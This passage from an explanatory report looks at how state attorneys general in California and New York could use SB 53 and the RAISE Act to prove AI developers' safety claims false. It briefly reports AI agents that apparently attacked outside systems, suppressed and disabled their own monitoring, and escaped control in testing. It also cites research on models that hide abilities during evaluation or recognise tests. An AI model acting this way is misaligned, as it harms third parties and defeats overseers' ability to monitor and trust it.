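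Developers would also promise less if they could not withdraw a promise. Anthropic wrote in February that it could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company facing a permanent legal duty would have more reason to choose the loose definition, and the public would learn less about which safeguards the company thought necessary for the risk.

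The objection to letting a developer rewrite its framework is that the company could drop its safety promises whenever it no longer wanted to keep them, including when pressure from a rival makes them hard to keep and they matter most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and that its separate legal framework was weaker, with no binding provisions on internal deployment.

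A developer can avoid future liability for breaking a commitment by first removing it from its framework. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said developers would have to be publicly accountable for their commitments or face penalties, but that accountability lasts only as long as the commitment stays in the text. The law has more effect on how a developer makes the change, because it has to change the rule before departing from it, put the change in writing and give a reason it can defend as true. This constrains a company that would rather ignore an inconvenient promise than be seen to withdraw it, but does little to restrain one willing to take the criticism.

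Legislators could strengthen the constraint with a small amendment providing that a weaker promise takes effect only when published. Anthropic already accepts that timing for its voluntary policy. The change would protect the public from unannounced reversals and still let developers tighten their safeguards immediately. It would not stop a company determined to lower its standards.

Anthropic has since slowed down, though no pledge clearly required it to. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its security and alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also called for a law letting regulators block the training, internal use or release of models whose risks they judged unacceptable. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE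 Act gives anyone that power.

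## How would an attorney general learn that a statement was false?

An attorney general can read a developer's system card, but the records that would prove it false are usually inside the company. For example, a card might claim that outside biologists tested a model for six weeks when they had it for six days. The contract, emails and access logs would show the real dates, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the developer to send them to the state. The attorney general would probably need a tip and then a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony.

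### What the state receives without a subpoena

| Record | Who receives it | How the attorney general can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, revisions and transparency reports | The public | On the developer's website |
| Passages blacked out of those documents | Nobody | Subpoena |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's DIGIT | From the office, if it agrees, or by subpoena |
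| Critical safety incident reports | The same two offices | From the office, if it agrees, or by subpoena |
| Employees' reports under SB 53 | Whichever permitted recipient the employee chooses | Directly, if the employee chooses the attorney general |
| Test logs, emails, contracts and drafts | Nobody | Subpoena |

In California, the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These would include the attorney general's department, but the office does not have to share the reports. The provision does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. California law lets state agencies help with investigations related to their own work, so an attorney general could seek a summary by asking the office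 to help with an investigation, but someone would first have to suspect that the summary was worth reading.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have given the attorney general much more information. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it required developers to send incident reports to the attorney general and to publish their internal-use assessments. The bill's author had also agreed to require developers to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds the developers had set. The final law sends incident reports to an office that may be better at handling emergencies but has no role in penalty cases.

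New York's office must consider sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general, but the New York State Senate's text sets no deadline for that decision and does not require the office to explain a refusal. A developer's confidential summary could therefore contradict its system card without the attorney general's staff comparing the two. Both states' offices must also publish annual reports on incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, but these will combine the incidents and omit company names.

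### Redacted passages

Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details where necessary in the documents they publish, but this permission does not cover the confidential summaries and incident reports.

An unredacted original could be very good evidence. Suppose a system card reports nine reassuring test results and blacks out a tenth as a trade secret, and the original shows that the model gave detailed help with a nerve agent in the tenth test. The state could argue that the redaction was unnecessary and that the card misled its readers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. Under the current laws, an attorney general needs a subpoena to get the original, unless the company hands it over voluntarily.

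The five-year retention rule covers only the information that the developer redacted, not the records behind the claims that it published in full. Neither law requires the developer to keep the access logs that would disprove the six-week claim. A company that routinely deleted internal messages after 90 days could lose the best evidence before anyone asked for it, although deleting messages to keep them from an investigator could be a crime.

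### Who might tip off the state

Employees are the most likely source, because they can know both what the company said and what it did. SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee, or use a contract to silence her, if she has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the attorney general, including through an existing whistleblower hotline, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with authority over her or over the problem. These protections do not cover reports to journalists.

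If the company punishes her, she can sue, and she has to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, that it would have punished her anyway. Other employees, such as a press officer who knows that a system card is false, can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation. The RAISE Act does not include whistleblower protection, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

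SB 53 also requires a large developer to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with anyone the report accuses. This creates a record of what the company's leaders knew. If a researcher reported in March that the six-week claim was false, and the directors saw the report in June, the company could hardly argue that it repeated the claim in good faith in July.

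The outside biologists would also know how long they had the model, but they have less protection. The July 2025 draft would have protected organisations that help a developer assess catastrophic risk, and their staff, if they disclosed violations to the attorney general. It would also have required the developer to publish how long each outside evaluator had access to the model, whether the evaluator was independent, and any limits on what it could disclose. The enacted law protects only the developer's employees, and the transparency report has to cover only "the extent to which" outside evaluators took part. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement may therefore wait for a subpoena before disclosing anything, since the agreement generally does not excuse it from complying with one.

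Watchdog groups can compare public documents, as the Midas Project did with the GPT-5.3-Codex system card and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This can expose a broken promise or a contradiction, but it would not reveal that a company had invented a test result.

Victims may know about an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. Developers sometimes volunteer information. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI, after reviewing its models' unexpected behaviour, disclosed that its agents had interacted with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. In California and New York, members of the public can report critical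 safety incidents to the state office, but the offices do not have to review those reports.

### Subpoenas in California

California's attorney general can demand evidence before filing a case. Under Public.law's *Government Code section 11180*, the head of a state department can investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, and the attorney general heads the Department of Justice. Public.law's *Government Code section 11181* lets the department demand documents, physical objects, testimony and written answers to questions, if they are relevant to the investigation. According to Justia's *2007 California Government Code Article 2. Investigations And Hearings* (2007), an earlier edition of the same statute, a company subpoenaed for testimony must produce the people best qualified to give it. A developer subpoenaed about its biology testing, for example, would have to send people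 who know about that testing.

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). The attorney general was investigating whether the concrete-block industry was breaking competition laws, and had subpoenaed the records of a manufacturer called Rocklite. The court held that he could do this without bringing charges. Quoting the U.S. Supreme Court, it compared the power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or even to make sure that it is not. A corporation also cannot withhold its records by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination.

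The court required that the department have authority to make the inquiry, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. A demand for all records of outside testing of one model would probably meet these requirements. A demand for every document that mentions safety would be easier to challenge at a company where most documents might mention it.

A company that objects to a subpoena can refuse to comply and state its reasons. The attorney general then has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and under Public.law's *Government Code section 11187* the company's objections can be decided only in that proceeding. The company therefore cannot ordinarily ask a state court to cancel the subpoena first. According to Public.law's *Government Code section 11188*, the court must order compliance if it finds that the department issued the subpoena properly,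 and disobeying that order is contempt of court.

Rocklite ignored the subpoena and the court's orders. The trial court fined the company $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until the company produced the documents. The California Supreme Court annulled the punishment because the papers lacked a required notice telling the recipient that he was accepting them on the company's behalf. The court did not decide whether the sales manager and office manager who received them were the right people to serve. A defect like that only delays an investigation, since the state can serve the papers again.

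Trade secrets are a better reason for restricting who sees a document than for refusing to produce it. A California official who reveals subpoenaed private information outside the permitted channels commits a misdemeanor. In one water-quality investigation, according to a decision published by the California Courts, a trial court enforced the subpoenas but added a protective order against public disclosure. Attorney-client privilege does allow a company to withhold its lawyers' confidential advice, but a test result does not become privileged just because someone emailed it to a lawyer.

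The statute still allows officials to use what they find as evidence in court and to share it with prosecutors in other states who agree to keep it confidential, so records that California obtained could support a case in New York. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. California sued the company about seven weeks later.

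### Subpoenas in New York

The RAISE Act does not include a subpoena power, so New York's attorney general would have to use another statute to issue subpoenas. The obvious choice is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality in business. The statute defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person, so a single false sentence in a published system card could count because the card has many readers. A lie told privately to one customer would be harder to bring under the statute.

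The New York Appellate Division's *Matter of Fulton Commons Care Ctr., Inc. v James* (2024) requires that an attorney general issuing a subpoena have authority to investigate, that the investigation have "an authentic factual basis", and that the evidence sought be reasonably related to it. The basis can fall short of probable cause but must be "more than isolated or rare complaints". Counsel Stack's *Schneiderman v. Rillen*, a case about a veterinarian who had worked for a pet business, explains that a subpoena can survive without evidence of complaints from third parties but not without any factual basis. For the six-week claim, an anonymous phone call might be too little, but a call from one of the biologists, with a copy of the contract, would probably be enough.

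In *Fulton Commons*, the attorney general was investigating whether a nursing home's owners had diverted money meant for patients. She subpoenaed tax returns from the owners' accountant, and the court upheld the subpoena. She could similarly subpoena a developer's outside evaluators or cloud provider for records that the developer had deleted or was slow to produce.

In New York, unlike in California, a company can itself ask a state court to cancel a subpoena, but it has to show that the attorney general lacks authority or a factual basis, or that the information sought is irrelevant. Courts presume that the attorney general acts in good faith, and they cancel a subpoena only if it is obvious that it will turn up nothing legitimate or if the information is "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry". Ignoring a subpoena at first costs very little, and the main pressure to comply comes later,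 from a court order. In a charities investigation described by the New York State Courts, the attorney general asked for $50 in costs, a $50 penalty and the court reporter's fees for the session the witness missed.

Some subpoena recipients in either state now have a third option, federal court. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a religious nonprofit could challenge a New Jersey subpoena for donor information there without waiting for a state court to enforce it. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the harm was to the group's First Amendment right of association. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* (2026) points out that the Court did not decide whether the subpoena was valid. An AI developer would struggle to show that a demand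 for its test logs harmed its right of association, though it might do better if a state demanded its correspondence with advocacy groups.

### What an audit would add

A subpoena can reach only records that exist, so if a developer never tested whether a model could evade its monitoring, no document will show that it could. The state working group whose report shaped SB 53 similarly wrote that the value of disclosure is "naturally limited by the information these developers have". The group recommended third-party assessment, but legislators dropped the annual audits that SB 53's July 2025 draft would have required from 2030. An earlier version of New York's bill also required independent audits, but neither law requires them now. DIGIT can consider additional reporting rules, but this power probably would not let it order an audit.

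Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, two years before the date in California's abandoned draft. An auditor who inspected the biology contract would find the six days without needing a tip. The audit could also show what the company knew. If an auditor told a developer that it had skipped a promised test, and the developer kept claiming full compliance, the good-faith exemption would be very hard to invoke. A clean audit would help the developer by giving it a reasonable basis for its claim, even if the auditor had missed something.

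Audits are better at catching some false statements than others. An audit of whether a company followed its framework might not cover an executive's claim in an interview that a model is harmless. An annual audit could also come months after the company released the model in question.

California's 2026 laws cover AI auditors (AB 1405) and bodies that verify AI systems (SB 813). Rules for auditors could make an audit more persuasive in court, because it would be harder for a developer to dismiss the findings as amateur work or for a state to dismiss a favourable report as a paid endorsement. But regulating auditors does not by itself mean that any particular developer will be audited.

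Verification would give an attorney general another account to compare with the system card. To win approval, a developer would have to describe its safeguards to the verifying body, and the attorney general could subpoena that description. A false claim to have passed verification would be among the easiest to disprove, because the verifying body would know whether it had approved the developer. But a genuine approval could become the developer's best evidence that its statements were reasonable.

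Illinois's audits could also matter in California and New York. A developer that operates in all three states will probably use much the same framework in each, and its audit reports are business records like any other. From 2028, a subpoena from California or New York could request every audit report prepared for Illinois as one of its first items.

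## How can a technical safety claim be proved false?

Even with a developer's internal records, an attorney general still has to show that a published claim was more likely than not false or misleading. A dated log can establish whether a company ran a test before release, but no single document is likely to establish whether a model could help a novice make a nerve agent.

Technical claims fall into four groups, according to the evidence that would disprove them. The examples are invented.

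| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence against it | Likely defence | Difficulty for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "We ran the full biology test before release." | Run dates, access logs, contracts, staff testimony | An earlier, shorter version counted as the full test | Low if the claim is specific |
| Measured result | "The model solved 18 of 40 tasks." | Raw outputs, scoring records, other runs | The company scored the tasks under a different definition | Low to moderate |
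| Effectiveness of a safeguard | "Our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests." | Internal tests, a new test by the state's experts, records of misuse | The figure was right for the requests the company tried | Moderate to high |
| Judgment | "The model does not cross our threshold." | Contrary advice from staff, omitted results, tests the company never ran | Specialists can reasonably disagree | High, unless the company's own records contradict it |

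One sentence can combine several kinds of claim. If a developer writes, "After six weeks of outside testing, we judge that the model does not cross our biological threshold", the state would do better to dispute the claim of six weeks of outside testing than the judgment about the threshold.

### Claims about what the company did

Specific claims about conduct are the easiest to disprove. If a developer says it finished a test before releasing a model on 5 March, but its logs show the first run was on 9 March, its only real defence is that the mistake was honest and reasonable. General claims about a company's practices are much harder to disprove, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found when it sued the software company SolarWinds.

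In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a SolarWinds product with thousands of customers. The company had published a "Security Statement" on its website describing its password rules, access controls and other precautions. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes the lawsuit the SEC filed in October 2023 against the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's security. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts, which he considered puffery. He let the claims about passwords and access controls in the Security Statement proceed because the SEC had alleged in enough detail that the company's practices differed materially from its description.

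The case weakened once both sides had gathered evidence. In 2025 the SEC agreed, in a joint statement of undisputed facts, that SolarWinds had implemented practices described in the Security Statement. These included enforcing password complexity and granting access by employees' roles, the two subjects that had survived the judge's ruling. A tentative settlement fell through, and on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to "the exercise of its discretion". The agency had also changed its enforcement priorities under a new administration, so the dismissal does not establish that the Security Statement was accurate.

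Some of the SEC's difficulties would not arise under the AI laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, the agency would have had to prove at trial that the defendants deceived investors knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Brown had not drafted the Security Statement, and the company had published it for customers nearly a year before the company had public investors. An attorney general suing under SB 53 or the RAISE Act would not need to identify a deceived investor or prove a state of mind, but the developer could still rely on the good-faith exemption.

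Falsity would still be hard to prove, because a company can truthfully say that it follows a practice even if it sometimes fails to. Suppose a developer writes, "We monitor internal use for attempts to evade oversight." Two unmonitored sessions in a year would not make the sentence false. The state would have to show that the monitoring did not exist, or that the gaps were common enough to mislead readers. If the developer had written "We monitor every session", one gap would make the claim false, though perhaps not materially so.

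Even a count of past incidents can be hard to prove false, because the two sides may be counting different things. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the higher figure comes from the company's own reports and does not represent 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The gap would be strong evidence of a false statement if OpenAI had presented 27 as the total, but much weaker evidence if it had published the 27 as examples, counted only incidents that reached outside systems, or found the others later.

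### Measured results

The state can check a measured result against the raw records, but it also has to know what the company was measuring. Texas faced this problem with Pieces Technologies, whose software uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. The two limits are equal, and a hospital could not judge either claim without knowing which errors Pieces counted as critical or severe.

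Texas investigated Pieces under the state's consumer-protection law and said the figures were "likely inaccurate". The two sides settled in September 2024, so no court ruled on the dispute. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces had to disclose clearly what its metrics meant or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that Pieces denied breaking the law. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement would expire after five years and that the company believed it had stated its rate accurately.

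A claimed error rate as low as 1 in 100,000 is easier to disprove than to support. Suppose Pieces counted errors per summary, and reviewers checked 1,000 random summaries and found two with severe errors. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size would contain two or more such summaries only about once in 20,000 tries, so the claim would almost certainly be false. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to sample, but someone would have had to check the sample. An AI developer that claims its model "almost never" assists with a dangerous request has the same problem.

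### Whether a safeguard works

A claim that a safeguard works covers untested conditions as well as tested ones. Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022 a scanner had reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

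*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv's scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, while the more reliable settings produced many more false alarms. Evolv could therefore have had good evidence for each of its main claims at a different setting and still have misled customers by making them together. AI safeguards involve a similar trade-off. If a developer reports that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests at a strict setting, but releases the model with a looser setting that refuses fewer legitimate questions, the 99% figure is accurate for the strict setting but not for the version people use.

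The FTC's second accusation concerned a report by a sports-security research centre, which Evolv had promoted as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* (Keller, 2025) reports that Evolv published a 25-page version of a 52-page report. It also describes a 2021 test at an Ohio football stadium, where the scanners missed two small handguns and detected only 58% of knives.

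The FTC would have needed only the drafts and correspondence to prove that the report was not independent. Proving that the scanners did not work as advertised would have taken incident records, sensitivity data and probably expert testimony. An attorney general who learns that a developer edited an outside evaluator's report should probably start with the claim that the report was independent, even if the model's dangers are the greater concern.

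Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying money. The settlement banned it from misrepresenting its products' accuracy or the results of any testing, and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. One of its founders said he was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of the technology". The FTC's complaint did allege repeated failures to detect weapons, but since the case never went to trial, no judge evaluated the evidence.

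### Why model tests are open to dispute

A developer usually relies on test scores to judge that its model does not cross a threshold, and specialists can disagree about what a low score means. The score depends heavily on how testers prompt the model, what tools they give it and whether they train it further on similar tasks. Developers call this work elicitation because it is meant to draw out abilities that a simple question would not reveal.

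Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide abilities unless the user supplied a password, and then tried to recover the abilities without it. Better prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training recovered the abilities of the models that hid them best. A developer that tried only prompting could therefore honestly report a score well below what the model can do. The state would have to show that a competent tester would have tried harder, or that the developer had promised in its framework to do so.

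Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its answers, but this ability gives an expert a reason to doubt reassuring results. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by a panel of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, making pre-release testing less reliable.

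The records can be unreliable too. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If a developer reported that its monitors had detected no attempts at evasion, a clean log from a system the agents could switch off would do little to support the claim, but it would not disprove it either.

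Experts can also accept the same test results and disagree about what they mean outside the test. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory virology, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI helped novices do the physical work, randomly assigning 153 people to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

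If a developer had said in 2025 that its model did not significantly help novices make a virus, the state's expert could reasonably have relied on the first result and the developer's expert on the second. The trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit, and newer models might give a different result. An attorney general would probably lose a case that depended only on this disagreement. The state's chances would be much better if the developer's own specialists had told the company that the model significantly helped novices.

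### A score near the threshold

Suppose a developer says in its framework that a model crosses its cyberattack threshold if it solves at least 50% of 40 tasks. Its system card for a new model reads, "The model solved 18 of 40 tasks (45%), which is below our threshold." The company's logs contain a second run on the same tasks, with better prompting, in which the model solved 24 of 40 (60%). The developer left this run out of the card.

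The first problem is the small number of tasks. If the 40 tasks stand for a wider class of cyberattacks, the score is only an estimate of how often the model would succeed at that class. One standard way to show the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. Where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

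If a model solves 18 of 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 60%, so the 50% threshold lies well inside it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would solve 18 or fewer tasks in almost a third of runs. If the model had solved 180 of 400 tasks, its score would still be 45%, but the interval would run from about 40% to just under 50%.

The second run is also inconclusive, because its interval, about 45% to 74%, includes the threshold. The developer could argue that the rise from 18 to 24 solved tasks was luck, but the state might answer by comparing the runs task by task. If the second run solved the same 18 tasks and six more, the improvement is probably real, because by chance six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. If it solved ten new tasks but failed four that the first run had solved, luck would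 be a plausible explanation. The state would therefore need the result for each task as well as the totals.

The model solved 18 of 40 tasks in the run that the developer reported, which is below the 50% threshold. Whether the card is false depends on how the framework defines crossing that threshold. If reaching 50% in any run counts, or reaching it under the developer's best elicitation, this model crossed the threshold and the statement "below our threshold" is false. If the framework refers only to a standard test with fixed prompts, and the first run was that test, the statement is true. Most disputes would probably fall between these two cases, because a framework that says only "scores 50%" does not identify which run counts.

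**The system card is probably misleading.** Readers would assume that the developer did not have a better score on the same tasks, especially one above the threshold, so the card is a half-truth even if every number in it is correct. The omitted score is also the fact readers would most want to know. Leaving out the Wilson interval is much less serious, because the developer published both numbers needed to calculate it.

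**Was it reasonable and in good faith?** That depends on why the developer left out the second run, and when it knew about it:

| Reason for omitting the second run | Likely result under the misstatement clause |
|---|---|
| The improved prompt accidentally contained answers, and staff recorded this before release. | Probably not misleading, because the second score was invalid |
| The run finished a week after the developer published the card. | The original statement was probably reasonable, but repeating it later would not be |
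| The developer tried ten equally good prompts, and only this run passed 50%. | Arguable, though the developer should have reported all ten runs |
| The author of the card did not know about the run, but the test team did. | Depends on whether the court treats the team's knowledge as the company's |
| Managers chose the lower score to avoid delaying the release. | Violation |

The developer in the third row has a reasonable argument, because the highest of ten scores can exaggerate a model's ability. A model with a true success rate of 45% would solve at least 24 of 40 tasks in about 4% of runs, so there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of this happening at least once in ten independent runs. But the lowest score can also understate a model's ability, and the possibility of a lucky result is a reason to publish and explain all ten scores, not just the one the developer published.

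The state could also rely on provisions other than the misstatement clause. If the second run was an assessment that the transparency report must summarise, the report is incomplete, and the good-faith exemption may not cover the omission. The developer would have to argue that the run was an experiment outside the framework. The adherence duty might also apply. If the second run counted, a developer that promised extra safeguards above 50% and released the model without them would be in breach.

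### Does a developer need evidence before it speaks?

The FTC does not always have to prove that a claim is false. Its substantiation doctrine, set out in a 1984 policy statement, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the company refers to a particular level of support, as in "tests prove", it must have at least that much. Otherwise the FTC considers factors such as the consequences of a false claim, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises first and tests later breaks the rule even if the test supports the claim. In the Evolv case, Ferguson describes the first count as concerning "false and unsubstantiated" claims, so the FTC could have won by proving either that the claims were false or that Evolv lacked a reasonable basis for them.

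If a developer claimed "Our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests" without ever measuring the filter, the FTC could win by showing that there was no measurement. Under a law that banned only false statements, the state would have to test the filter and find that it blocked less than 99%.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act mentions a duty to have evidence for safety statements, and California law elsewhere suggests that the omission matters. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a California appeals court held that a private group suing over advertisements for homeopathic products had to prove the claims false and could not require the company to prove them true. The court noted that the legislature had let prosecutors, but not private parties, demand the evidence behind certain advertising claims, under section 17508 of the Business and Professions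 Code. The legislature could have given the attorney general a similar power over safety statements in SB 53, but did not.

The good-faith exemption comes closer to the FTC's doctrine, because a developer that had no evidence for its statement will struggle to show that it was reasonable. But the exemption matters only after the state has shown that the statement is false or misleading. A court is unlikely to read the exemption as adding a duty to gather evidence, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed it among the changes that narrowed the bill by "limiting the prohibition".

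The state could still challenge many unsupported claims as misleading. "Our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests" implies that someone measured the filter, and readers would feel deceived if they learned that nobody had, even if the figure were correct. "Our tests show" and "we have confirmed" also imply that the developer did the work. Because a system card is a technical document, even a plain statement such as "the model cannot help design a nerve agent" probably implies that the developer investigated this. The AI laws may therefore work almost like the FTC's doctrine for specific claims in a system card, though not for casual remarks in interviews.

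A test that a developer runs after publishing a claim can help show that the claim was true all along, which is a complete defence to an accusation of falsehood. It can't show that the developer had a reasonable basis when it made the claim. A developer that guessed 99% and later measured 99.2% would have a good defence if accused of publishing a false number, but not if accused of implying that it had already measured it.

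### Expert witnesses

When a case depends on test results, judges will usually need expert witnesses to explain them, and each state has its own rules on which experts can testify. In California, the leading case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental-implant company claimed that the university had ruined a clinical trial of its product. The company's expert compared it with the industry's largest companies to estimate its lost profits, and his top estimate was more than $1 billion. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony as speculative. Under *Sargon*, a judge can exclude an opinion if the material the expert used does not support it or if other experts would not reasonably rely on that material, but the judge may not choose between two properly supported opinions.

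In California, the side offering evidence from a new scientific technique must also show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique as reliable, under *People v. Kelly* (1976). New York uses a similar test from the federal case *Frye v. United States* (1923). New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, added in *Parker v. Mobil Oil* (2006) that an expert who uses accepted science must also have enough facts to apply it to the case. It rejected testimony that benzene in petrol had caused a man's leukaemia, because the experts had not adequately established how much benzene he had been exposed to.

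An expert who calculated a Wilson interval or counted the tasks in a developer's logs would have little trouble under either state's rules, because those methods are long established. Rerunning a developer's test with better prompts would probably also be acceptable if the expert kept a full record and the results were repeatable. An expert who used a model's internal activity to argue that it had deliberately failed a test would have much more trouble, because researchers still debate how reliable such methods are.

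The same rules could exclude a developer's evidence. In *People v. Williams* (2020), the New York Court of Appeals held that a trial judge should have held a hearing on the reliability of DNA software before admitting its results. A city laboratory had developed the software and was its only user, and the court wanted support from scientists with no professional interest in its acceptance. A developer that defended its system card with a secret, in-house test could face the same objection, which would be easier to answer if outside researchers had used the test and published their results.

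Expert testimony admitted under these rules can still be rejected, because judges in both states usually leave disagreements between qualified experts to whoever decides the facts. In Unfair Competition Law cases brought by the government, a judge decides the facts, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that the parties have no right to a jury. Whether a developer could demand a jury in a case under SB 53 itself is unsettled.

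To repeat a developer's evaluation, the state's expert would also need the same version of the model and the original tasks, prompts and scoring rules. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to keep any of these. If only a later version of the model still existed, the expert could show what that version can do, but the developer would reply that its statement was about a different model.

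## What has punishing lies to regulators achieved in other industries?

SB 53 is less than a year old, so nobody yet knows whether penalties for false safety statements make AI safer. There are longer records in aviation, self-driving cars and diesel engines. In each industry, American authorities punished a company for misleading the officials who were checking its product.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

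Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of its older 737. The new plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up during sharp, high-speed turns. Passenger flights never make such turns, but the plane had to handle them to get approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically.

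One group at the FAA decided whether the plane was airworthy, and another decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need to fly it. Boeing wanted the training group to require no more than Level B, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Level D would have required a full-flight simulator, costing airlines much more and making the plane harder to sell.

In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn, as originally designed. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the plane's whole speed range, including the low speeds of takeoff and landing. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally approved Level B in August 2016. Boeing admitted these facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), under which prosecutors filed a charge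 but suspended it while the company met certain conditions.

Three months later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them. The colleague was probably right up to that point. But over the next two months the chief pilot twice asked the training group to leave MCAS out of its report, saying it worked only outside normal flight, and neither man corrected the group's mistake. The group's 2017 report required only Level B training. Neither the report nor U.S. airlines' pilot manuals mentioned MCAS.

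A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. MCAS activated on both flights.

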